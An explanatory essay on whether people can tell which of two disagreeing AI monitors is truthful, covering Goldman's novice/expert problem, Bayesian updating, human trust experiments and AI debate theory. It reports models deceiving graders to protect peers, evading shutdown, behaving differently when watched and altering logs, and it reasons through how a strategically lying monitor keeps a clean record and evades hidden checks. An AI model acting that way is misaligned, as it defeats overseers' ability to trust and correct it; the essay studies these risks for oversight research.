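# When AI Monitors Disagree: Can Humans Tell Which One Is Truthful?

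## What is the problem of conflicting AI monitors?

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines another AI system's conduct and reports on it to people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, says in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors while they train, evaluate and deploy models. One reason is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using online services, now do more than any staff could read through. The Indian Express describes a basic arrangement in which the monitor looks at each action an agent proposes and, if the action seems harmful, pauses the run and sends the case to a human reviewer.

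Monitoring is part of the field of scalable oversight, which seeks ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two earlier definitions of the term. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition concerns overseers' time and the second their ability, so a method that saves time may not help people supervise systems more capable than they are.

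The ability problem is worst when a system is superhuman, meaning more capable than the best human experts at a given task. The same system can be superhuman at writing software but mediocre at guessing what customers want. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that no single expert can verify a system's work from end to end on a task where it is superhuman.

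Much of the hope for AI monitors is that they could help prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. A single system planning a takeover would have to hide its preparations from its developers, who may be easy to fool. If many other AI systems are watching, it also has to fool or recruit all of them, since one report could end the plan. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, called this idea "AI checks and balances" and suggested training auditor systems that are rewarded for showing that an answer people liked is misleading. Eric Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, would have competing AI systems propose and criticise plans, people choose among the plans, and specialised monitors watch the execution and report back. Drexler thinks designers can get trustworthy answers from a set of systems without trusting any one of them,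 because any one critic might break up a conspiracy.

All of this assumes that people will know what to do with a report when it arrives.

### Two reports and four hours

Suppose a company relies on an AI system to write its software, and the system has produced an update. Two AI monitors have examined it. Monitor A reports that the update is safe, and Monitor B reports that it contains a hidden fault. A manager who cannot read the code has four hours to decide whether to install it. The manager is the judge in this case. A judge is the person or AI system that has to adjudicate, meaning decide which of the conflicting reports to believe.

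Calling in a programmer helps only as long as programmers can follow the code. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) assumes that reviewers will eventually be unable to judge every change. It proposes that they instead review the decisions and contracts (statements of what each part of the software must do) that every change has to respect, since these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. This is sensible, but it does little to help the manager. The manager can approve a rule that no update may send customer data outside the company, but A and B disagree about whether this particular update follows that rule.

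### The argument in premises

The worry is that monitor A could be dishonest, monitor B honest, and B's warning worth nothing. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A monitor's report prevents harm only if people believe it and act on it.
2. Monitors will sometimes send people conflicting reports, meaning reports on the same matter that cannot all be true.
3. When the work is superhuman, people cannot verify the reports by examining the work themselves.
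4. People have no reliable indirect way of telling which report to believe either.
5. While a conflict stays unresolved, people carry on much as if nobody had warned them.
6. So a dishonest monitor can neutralise an honest one by contradicting it.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three premises without the fourth and fifth. People who cannot check a surgeon's work can still ask about the surgeon's record, and a manager who does not know which monitor is right can still decide not to install the update.

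Premise 1 describes one particular design, though it may seem obvious. If monitor B could block the update by itself, its warning would take effect without the manager, and some of the manager's control would have passed to B. Where people do make the decision, they can also cause the check to fail. Among the failures that METR found in its own basic monitor, The Indian Express lists the case in which the monitor flags an action and the human reviewer wrongly clears it. Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends on how much people still supervise once AI systems do the checking.

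Premise 2 depends on which monitors a company installs. Adding monitors, or choosing ones with rival interests, changes how often their reports conflict and how likely it is that at least one monitor is honest.

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) briefly defends premise 3. It proposes that isolated superintelligent systems check one another's proofs of safety. It argues that people should not do the checking because they may be unable to follow the proofs, they are far slower, and a superintelligent system may be able to trick them into accepting an invalid proof. These are good reasons to doubt that a person can check a whole proof, but weaker reasons to doubt that a person can check one step of it. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether cross-examination can reduce a dispute to something a person can check.

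The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Karnofsky illustrated the difficulty with an eight-year-old who has asked one adult to watch for signs that another adult is deceiving the child. The first adult says it is happening, the second denies it, and the child has to work out who is right. Karnofsky called this "genuinely uncertain" and said it depends on the details. Two researchers, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, later debated the same point in the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion of a fictional scenario that ends in AI takeover. Davidson thought it too pessimistic to assume that AI systems would only make deals with each other, because a single faction that sided with humans could report all the rest. Finnveden replied that beyond some level of capability, people would probably be "unable to adjudicate" which factions were dangerous.

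Davidson replied that some evidence of plotting is easy for people to understand, such as an attempt by a system to copy itself to outside computers, or an experiment showing that it knew the right answer and withheld it. A careful plotter would avoid leaving such evidence and would stick to schemes too complicated for another AI system to explain to people. Davidson granted that this was plausible, but noted that avoiding such evidence would also rule out many schemes. If that is right, the conclusion in step 6 holds for only some plots, and the size of the problem depends on how many dangerous plots leave no evidence that people can recognise. Neither participant in the exchange offered data. Three bodies of research are relevant: how people choose between experts they cannot check, how well people judge between disagreeing AI systems in experiments, and whether weaker AI systems can judge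 between stronger ones on people's behalf.

Premise 5 is about defaults. If undecided managers install updates, a dishonest monitor defending a faulty update only has to keep the manager undecided until the four hours run out. The premise therefore depends on whether people can simply stop whenever monitors disagree, which depends on how often they would have to stop.

### Why two monitors disagree

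From the manager's chair every conflict looks the same: one report says "safe" and another says "fault". The causes can be quite different, though.

An AI monitor may lie to protect another AI system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight leading models of the time on tasks where doing the job honestly would lead to another AI system being shut down. In one task, according to a later replication, the model had to grade another system's work against a benchmark, and the experimenters had chosen work that would fail. All eight models protected the other system in some form without being told to, for instance by introducing deliberate errors or disabling the shutdown process. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Fortune, 2026) reported that some models graded honestly when they believed people were watching and fudged the scores when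 they did not.

The replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), covered five of those models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, though not its size. It also found that models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI system facing shutdown, which counts against interpreting the behaviour as loyalty among AI systems. The behaviour seems to have been knowing, because when one model, Kimi K2.5, misbehaved, its written reasoning nearly always noted the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. These were staged office scenarios, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed monitor would lie, but the results show that a monitor can give a false report without anyone asking for one.

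A monitor may also be wrong without lying. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of various actions, such as software patches. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as something they had just produced than when it appeared in a fresh conversation as material from outside. The effect was strongest when they really had produced it. In fresh conversations, a patch that passed its tests scored higher than one that failed in about 99 of 100 random pairings. When models rated a patch in the same turn in which they wrote it, the figure fell to about 89. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out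 of 10 in a fresh conversation, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own act.

Khullar and colleagues think this bias probably doesn't have the same causes as deliberate collusion. The manager could easily run into it. Suppose monitor A is the system that wrote the update, asked to review it at the end of the same session, and monitor B is another copy of the same model in a fresh conversation. A and B could then contradict each other without either being dishonest.

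The remaining possibility is that both monitors reasoned well from different evidence. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes this precise by grouping together the situations that produce the same reading for a given monitor. A monitor that sees only test results puts a clean update in the same group as one whose fault stays dormant until next March. A monitor that sees the code may be able to separate the two. On this account, adding a monitor lets a set of monitors jointly distinguish more situations only if the new monitor separates at least one pair that the existing set cannot. The monitors worth adding are therefore those that see something new, and they are also well placed to contradict the existing ones.

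Differences in evidence can also be deliberate. According to the 2026 investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, about a fifth of those agents attempted to alter the logs of what they had done. A monitor that reads a doctored record will disagree with one that reads an intact copy, and it will be wrong without intending to deceive.

Each cause calls for its own remedy. If A and B saw different evidence, the manager can have them exchange it. If A is suffering from a bias like the one Khullar and colleagues found, running A again in a fresh conversation may cure it. Neither step exposes a liar, who can claim to have weighed B's evidence and found it harmless, or can put an earlier false report down to an honest mistake. (If A and B agree on what the update does and differ only over whether that is acceptable, their dispute is about values, which is a different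 problem.)

### Asking a third AI system

A manager with four hours and no programming skills would naturally ask another AI system, C, which of the two is right. If C examines the update and agrees with A, the manager still has to decide whether to believe C, and C's report is no easier to check than A's.

Suppose the manager starts with no idea whether to believe A or B, and C is right in 90 per cent of such disputes, whichever side is correct. If C agrees with A, the manager should be 90 per cent confident in A. But the 90 per cent accuracy is an assumption. If C tends to make the same mistakes as A, its accuracy in these disputes could be 50 per cent or lower, and the manager would see the same report from C. A fourth system, D, could be used to check C, but then someone would have to check D.

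*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) relates this problem to Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards. It considers an AI component that learns from a responsible person's recorded decisions and applies them to an AI agent at the agent's own speed. Two safeguards address the question of who monitors the monitor. Operators can require the component to run on a different model from the agent, because models tend to score their own outputs favourably and copies of one model may collude. The component may also refuse an action, narrow it or demand further approval, but only the person may approve it. The chain of oversight therefore ends with a human, but that human is the manager, who still has two contradictory reports and must decide whether to install the update.

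It is also hard to say what kind of system C should be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in its online answer *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, objects that C has to be clever enough to see through A's tricks but not so clever that people have to worry about C betraying them too. The regress stops only where something other than another AI's report gives people a reason to trust one of the systems. For example, C might point to a single fault that the manager can see by running the program, or it might have a track record on past disputes whose true answers the company later learned from a source other than the monitors.

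### Rivalry among AI systems and control by people

Discussions of AI checks and balances often confuse whether rival AI systems restrain one another with whether people control the result. Peter McCluskey (2022) shows the difference in *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, a response to the Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) *Gaming the Future* expects a variety of AI systems to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. McCluskey contrasted this with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's concern that the systems might deal with one another by voluntary agreement, with proper checks and balances, and still behave towards humans as "an unchecked government". McCluskey expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two views but could not tell which was closer.

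McCluskey's most everyday example is cats. Cats are good at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. But humans also talk to one another, decide what should happen to cats, and have them spayed. Cats have no say in this, even though humans disagree about many things.

In the software company, the two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose A and B come from competing developers, each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and either can block an update. Very few faulty updates would get through, so the rivalry would work as a restraint. But the manager would have contributed nothing, and would not notice if A and B agreed to let a faulty update through. Now suppose the company has only monitor B, which supports each warning with a short test that the manager can run. There is no rivalry, but the manager has some control, at least over the faults that B reports.

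An experiment in which AI systems expose one another's misconduct is therefore evidence about whether AI systems can restrain one another. To learn whether people are in control, experimenters have to give a judge two conflicting reports about something the judge cannot check, and count how often the judge believes the true one.

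## How can people choose between experts they cannot check?

Philosophers have long asked how a layperson can recognise an expert. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, framed the question in a way that much later work has adopted, and called it the novice/2-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other on a question that a novice cannot settle, and the novice has to decide whom to believe without time to become an expert. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind, but Goldman thought that a novice could sometimes have good reasons for trusting one expert more than the other.

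The manager with four hours and two contradictory reports is such a novice. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation, also compares people who use AI systems whose conclusions they cannot confirm to novices who consult experts. The manager can't decide whether to believe A or B by following the principle, held by some philosophers, that it is reasonable to believe what one is told unless there is a reason not to. That principle supports believing both equally.

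### What two conflicting reports are worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, shows exactly how much the two reports should change the odds that the update is safe. Suppose each monitor is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the update is safe or faulty, and the two make their mistakes independently. The manager multiplies the old odds by one ratio for each report to get the new odds. Each ratio is the chance of getting that report if the update is safe, divided by the chance of getting it if the update is faulty.

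The ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9, for A's report of "safe" and 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, for B's report of "fault". Their product is 1, so the reports cancel out. If 95 in 100 earlier updates were safe, the manager should still be 95 per cent confident that this one is safe.

Now suppose the manager believes that A is right 95 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. The odds shift by

(0.95/0.05) × (0.20/0.80) = 19 × 0.25 = 4.75

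in favour of "safe". A manager who started at even odds should now be about 83 per cent confident that the update is safe. If the manager had those two figures the wrong way round, and B were really the 95 per cent monitor, the right answer would be about 17 per cent. The reports are the same in both cases. All the information lies in knowing which monitor is more reliable.

However, the two reports cancel exactly only if each monitor errs equally often in both directions, and real monitors may not. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each misses 30 per cent of faults but raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of safe updates. B's report of "fault" is then much stronger evidence than A's report of "safe", and together they multiply the odds of a fault by about 21. The manager could side with B without thinking B is the better monitor, but would still need to know how often each monitor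 makes each kind of mistake and to assume that B is not raising false alarms on purpose.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman listed five sources of evidence a novice might use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are the obvious place to start, but most of what an expert says in a technical dispute is what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that the novice has no way to tell whether it is true. Goldman thought the novice could still learn something from how the dispute goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman admitted that a well-coached witness can give the same impression. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, is more sceptical and doubts that this kind of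 evidence has any substantial weight, because a quack might perform as well as a real expert or better. The doubt seems stronger for AI monitors, since a dishonest A that is as capable as B should rarely be short of a reply. (Experiments on debate between AI systems test whether a structured exchange does better.)

Agreement from other experts counts as evidence for a claim only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose slavish followers agree with him whether or not he is right, and ten copies of monitor A could agree with it in the same way.

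The third source is appraisal. Human experts have degrees and professional accreditation, and a monitor might have a benchmark score or a favourable report from an outside evaluator. But an appraisal of a monitor is mostly a count of how often it was right on cases with known answers, so it has the same weaknesses as a track record.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The manager can likewise ask whether A is the model that wrote the update, which matters given the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. But while a drug company's payments are documented, there may be no document that would show the manager if training had given a monitor aims its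 developer did not intend. B may be biased too, since a monitor whose training rewarded it for finding faults may report too many.

Goldman also compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. This comparison may help the manager more than some items on the list. B can name the file that contains the alleged fault, and the manager can check an access log, without any programming skill, to see whether A opened it. If A never opened the file, the conflict probably has an innocent cause and the manager has a good reason to prefer B on this point. If A did open it, the log cannot show whether A described the contents honestly.

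Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. Goldman argued that novices can later check answers they could not judge when they were given, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A novice can therefore confirm that someone is good at predicting eclipses without learning any astronomy.

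Software often works like this, since people can notice that a program has crashed without reading its code. The company is also better placed than Goldman's juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses. The company can run a monitor on thousands of old updates whose faults are now known and count how many of those faults it catches.

The method works less well where results are hidden or slow to appear. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, a review of research on how laypeople evaluate experts, separates "show-it" from "know-it" performances by how visible, measurable and immediate they are. In the review's terms, predicting a crash is close to a show-it performance, while establishing that an update contains nothing that will activate next March, as reports like A's aim to do, is much closer to a know-it one.

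Goldman's own verdict on the novice's prospects was mixed, a cause for "neither elation nor gloom".

### Does it take an expert to use the evidence?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) accepts that people use Goldman's sources and that these are the right things to look at. Levy objects that using them well in a real dispute takes the expertise novices lack.

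Agreement among experts is hard for a layperson to interpret. People who deny human-caused climate change often grant that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. To answer them, a layperson would have to know how much of climate scientists' reliance on one another's work is appropriate, and that varies from field to field. Experts' interests are similarly hard to judge, because each side accuses the other of being swayed by money, and a layperson needs some knowledge of how research funding works to tell which accusation is serious.

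In Levy's example about track records, new brake pads that work show that a car mechanic is good at fitting them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, a customer would need something like a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. Monitor A's record could have the same gap. If A has cleared a thousand updates and none crashed, A is probably good at ruling out crashes, but a fault that quietly copies customer data to an outside computer would not have shown up in that record.

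According to Levy, the five sources let people extend trust they already have, but cannot create trust where it is missing. Two managers who both apply Goldman's criteria conscientiously can still disagree about whether to accept the developer's figures for A, because only one of them trusts the developer.

The objection is a good one, but it applies less well to monitors than to climate science. Levy grants that some track records are easy for anyone to check, but thinks this rarely helps because disputes of that kind get settled quickly, so the ones that last are hard. The climate dispute has lasted, partly because well-funded opponents have worked to keep it confusing. The dispute between A and B is only a few minutes old, so even an easy dispute would not have been settled yet, and the manager may find that this one is easy. Levy also allows, in a footnote, that judging between two answers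 may take less expertise than working one out, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about.

The best reply is to have an institution, rather than each layperson, judge who is competent. Grundmann argues that laypeople should first trust science as a system that selects competent people through training, open competition and criticism, and then follow the consensus among those people. Laypeople should withdraw this trust if they learn, perhaps from journalists, of fraud or of the exclusion of dissenters. Levy reaches a similar conclusion and would focus on institutions that make signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability more closely.

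For monitors, the equivalent would be an independent body that plants known faults in software and publishes how often each monitor finds them. Instead of assessing A and B, the manager would only have to judge whether the testing body is honest and competent, as managers routinely do with auditors.

Unlike Grundmann's version, though, it has a limit. Science can select experts because other scientists can check their work. When the software is superhuman, the testing body's staff are novices too. They can measure how well A finds planted faults that people understand, but they have to assume that A does about as well, and is about as honest, on faults that no person could have designed.

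### A perfect record from a dishonest monitor

That assumption fails if the monitor lies strategically. Suppose A reports honestly whenever the company could later discover the truth, and lies only when the company could not. A's record includes only cases the company could check, so it contains no lies, however many A has told.

In Bayesian terms, a monitor's record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest monitor would be more likely to produce it than a dishonest one. An equally skilled strategic liar would produce the same record as an honest monitor, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and we can't use the record to tell them apart, even after a million cases.

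The effect on the manager's decision is large. In the earlier case, A was right 95 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that A is a strategic liar who would call this update safe whatever it contained, the chance of A reporting "safe" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955 for a safe update and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145 for a faulty one. A's report then multiplies the odds that the update is safe by about 6.6 instead of 19. With B's report included, the combined multiplier falls from 4.75 to about 1.6. Another thousand correct reports from A on checkable updates would not reduce the 10 per cent chance that it is a strategic liar.

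The obvious fix is to hide from the monitor which cases the company can check. If the company plants faults in some updates that look ordinary, a monitor that lies about ordinary updates will sometimes lie about a planted one and be caught. This works only while the monitor can't recognise the tests, because a model may behave differently when it thinks people are watching, as some did in the tests that Fortune reported. Hidden checks also work much better against a monitor that lies often than against one that lies rarely, and in a takeover attempt a dishonest monitor might need only one lie at the right moment. If the company secretly checks one update in a hundred, and A lies only once and can't tell which updates are tests, the chance of catching the lie is 1 per cent.

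Records can mislead even when every monitor is honest. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, and some reasoned more accurately than others. Everyone could see everyone else's record of predictions, correctly scored. In one version, the scientists relied only on their own tosses. In the other, they also averaged in the opinions of those with the best records so far. The second community was less accurate and worse at recognising its most accurate members. Huang attributes this to the community settling too early on a few people's opinions. The model concerns experts choosing one another, so it does not show that the manager would do better to ignore records. It does give a company a reason not to let its monitors see the top-scoring monitor's conclusions before making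 their own reports.

### How people respond to an adviser's record

The discussion so far covers what a careful reasoner could learn from a record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on what people actually do, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants began by answering 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. People in the first two experiments got about half of them right, as they would by guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in typed conversations of up to five minutes, and answered them again. In most groups the adviser was an AI model that the experimenters had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false.

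To give the adviser a track record, the experimenters had it argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the experimenters counted how many participants switched. Some groups also received ground-truth feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation from a source other than the adviser. The table shows the share of participants who followed the adviser on the fifth question.

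| Experiment | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of the fifth question | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure of the fifth question | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: 97 students, confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
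| 4: 140 adults with an AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: 123 adults with a human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The third experiment is the most informative because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. With feedback, 67 per cent followed the adviser that had always been right and 21 per cent followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance, so people were not detectably less likely to follow an adviser after four wrong answers in a row. About 217 other participants saw only a one-line hint from the AI adviser instead of having a conversation. Fewer of them switched, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25 per cent switched when the adviser had always been right and 6 per cent when it had always been wrong, compared with 19 and 16 per cent without feedback.

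The 67 per cent figure is also a cause for concern. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The adviser with the perfect record therefore behaved like a strategic liar, giving four right answers and then a wrong one. Two-thirds of the people who had seen its record confirmed gave up a correct answer in which the average participant had been 95 per cent confident. Feedback protected people against the adviser that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the one that was wrong only on the last question.

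In the fourth experiment, 83 per cent of people who disagreed with the AI adviser on the first question switched to its answer, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI systems starts high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of failure.

Even participants who noticed the failures had trouble interpreting them. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had always been wrong before the final question rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent of them followed it on that question. When asked why it had said false things, they scored honest error (5.7) almost the same as instructions to mislead (5.9). The manager would want to know which explanation was right, because a monitor that makes mistakes may need only a better test suite, while one that lies should not be reviewing updates.

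Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers had only a limited advantage when arguing for the truth, so people may still need an adviser's record to judge whom to trust. Across conversations in which that record could not explain the result, advisers persuaded 81 per cent of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 71 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. Nearly all of the gap came from people who were already confident. The estimated advantage was about 17 percentage points for someone 90 per cent sure of their original answer, and about 1 point for someone 50 per cent sure. A manager who cannot read code has no confident opinion about it, and so would probably gain little from this advantage. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The advantage may not even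 come from truth itself, because the models might simply argue better for whatever answer they would have given on their own.

The experiments used short sessions and general-knowledge questions, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so people with more at stake might be more careful. The larger difference from the manager's case is that each participant had only one adviser. Disagreement between two advisers would have shown participants that at least one was wrong, which those without feedback could not otherwise know for sure. That might have made them more careful, or they might simply have picked the more likeable adviser. The 48 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often a manager would believe a dishonest monitor over an honest one.

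## Can cross-examination shrink a dispute to something a person can check?

Goldman's novice has to judge the experts because he can't judge the dispute itself. Debate is meant to turn the dispute into something he can judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems see the same question, and each chooses an answer, which can be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements before a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

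In their example, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one system can't find a way to change the judge's mind again and gives up. The full case for either place is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single branch, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather in February. If both systems play well, one branch is enough, because each has steered towards the point where its opponent is weakest.

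A debater loses if a single point is refuted, even if all their other points stand. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this unnatural, since someone who hears one moving argument and one misleading one may still side with the moving one. The proposal also depends on their central claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting.

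*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case very close to the manager's. B claims one function in the update returns a wrong value on a particular input. A defends the value by tracing the function step by step. B picks out the one step that calls a library (ready-made code) and says the library does not behave as A claims. A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that the company runs a different version. The manager, who cannot read the code, can look up the version number.

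Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. Once a system has learned that false answers lose, people could use its answers without holding a debate. The manager needs a live debate and cannot assume that either monitor has been trained this way.

### What the PSPACE result means

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. According to the theorem, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can still get the right answer to problems that would take far too long to work through.

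Cross-examination can reduce a dispute over a count of prime numbers to a question about a single number. Suppose A claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. A must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so A has to misstate at least one of them to reach 169. B points to a half with a wrong count, A splits that half again, and after about ten halvings they disagree only about whether one number is prime. The judge checks that number and confirms that A's figures add up at each step. But B has to know which half is wrong, and may have to count the primes itself to find out.

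The precise version models the judge as a procedure, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. If the judge answers question q alone, debate can handle only the problems that such a procedure can solve, which form the class P. If one system may offer a supporting statement x for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. If a rival may then reply with y, the judge's verdict depends on whether there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

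When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the correct answer. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem already shows that any PSPACE problem has the form of such a chain of alternating choices, and the debaters make those choices. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

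### From a million steps to 23 bits

A polynomial amount of work could still be far more than a manager can do in four hours. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. It measures this in bits (0s and 1s) and describes the disputed question as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one by a simple rule such as AND or OR.

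The proof uses cross-examination, in which one side writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single mistake in it. Suppose the company forbids any update that both reads customer data and contacts an outside computer. This update reads a backup copy of the customer file and contacts an outside computer over the web, so it breaks the rule. A wants the manager to believe the update follows the rule, and has to write down a value for each of three gates.

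| Gate | Rule | Correct value | A writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads customer file (0) OR reads backup copy (1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | uses the web (1) OR sends email (0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 1 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |

A's record ends in 0, meaning no violation. B points to gate 1. The manager reads the 0 that A wrote there and the two facts that feed the gate, 0 and 1. Since 0 OR 1 is 1, A's entry is wrong and A loses. The manager never looks at the other gates. If A had written the correct value at gate 1 and lied only at gate 3, B would have pointed to gate 3.

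The same reasoning shows that an honest side, whether A or B, can always win on a circuit of any size. When the correct final value is 1 and A claims it is 0, B can point to the earliest false value in A's record. The values that feed it are true, so the false value cannot follow from them. If A's record has no false values, it ends in 1, and B can point to that instead. When the correct final value is 0 and A records every gate honestly, any gate B points to will be correct, and A wins.

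The judge first reads which gate B has chosen. That takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, because each extra bit doubles the number of gates B can tell apart. The judge then reads three more bits, A's value for that gate and the two values that feed it. The total is at most

log₂(size) + 3.

A computation of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) gates needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit. A still has to write out every value and B has to search them, so only the judge saves any work.

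Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied the same method to the judge. In a debate of the 2018 kind, the judge's procedure for picking the winner is itself a computation of polynomial size, so A can write it out too and B can point to one mistake in it. For a question n bits long, the judge then has to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n. The questions that a judge can settle this way are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the help of a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read reduces that by about three bits at most.

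Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge must read about 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard the question is. That is closer to a minimum than a general figure, because the constant depends on the problem. If the judge's procedure took n³ gates, the bound would be about 63 bits. The manager could read 63 bits almost as easily as 23, so the number of bits is not the difficulty.

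### Does a monitor's report fit the theorem?

The proof assumes that the question breaks into steps whose rules everyone accepts, that an honest side can find a false step, and that the judge is right about the step they finally check.

Reports on what software does can be broken into steps. Running the update on a given input is a computation, so A and B could settle its result in the way just described. Reports on what an AI agent did are messier, but they can often be broken into steps too, because an agent acts through a series of commands and messages. For example, the manager can look up whether the agent sent a certain file at 14:05.

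Cross-examination is much harder to apply to reports on what an AI system intends. Suppose B says that the system that wrote the update planted the fault on purpose. If writing the update took a computation of a million billion gates, A and B could settle the value of any one gate with 53 bits. But the manager would learn only that some number inside the system was a 1. Nobody has a circuit that takes those numbers and returns "planted on purpose", so there is no final gate to dispute. B would have to argue from conduct instead, perhaps by showing that the system writes clean code whenever it believes that people are testing it. That might well persuade the manager, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the manager will weigh such evidence correctly.

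Irving and colleagues saw part of this problem. A debate follows one line of argument, but many judgments combine several. They suggested that a debater could summarise the combined evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. They thought this would work when the parts combine in a simple way, such as addition, but were unsure about other cases.

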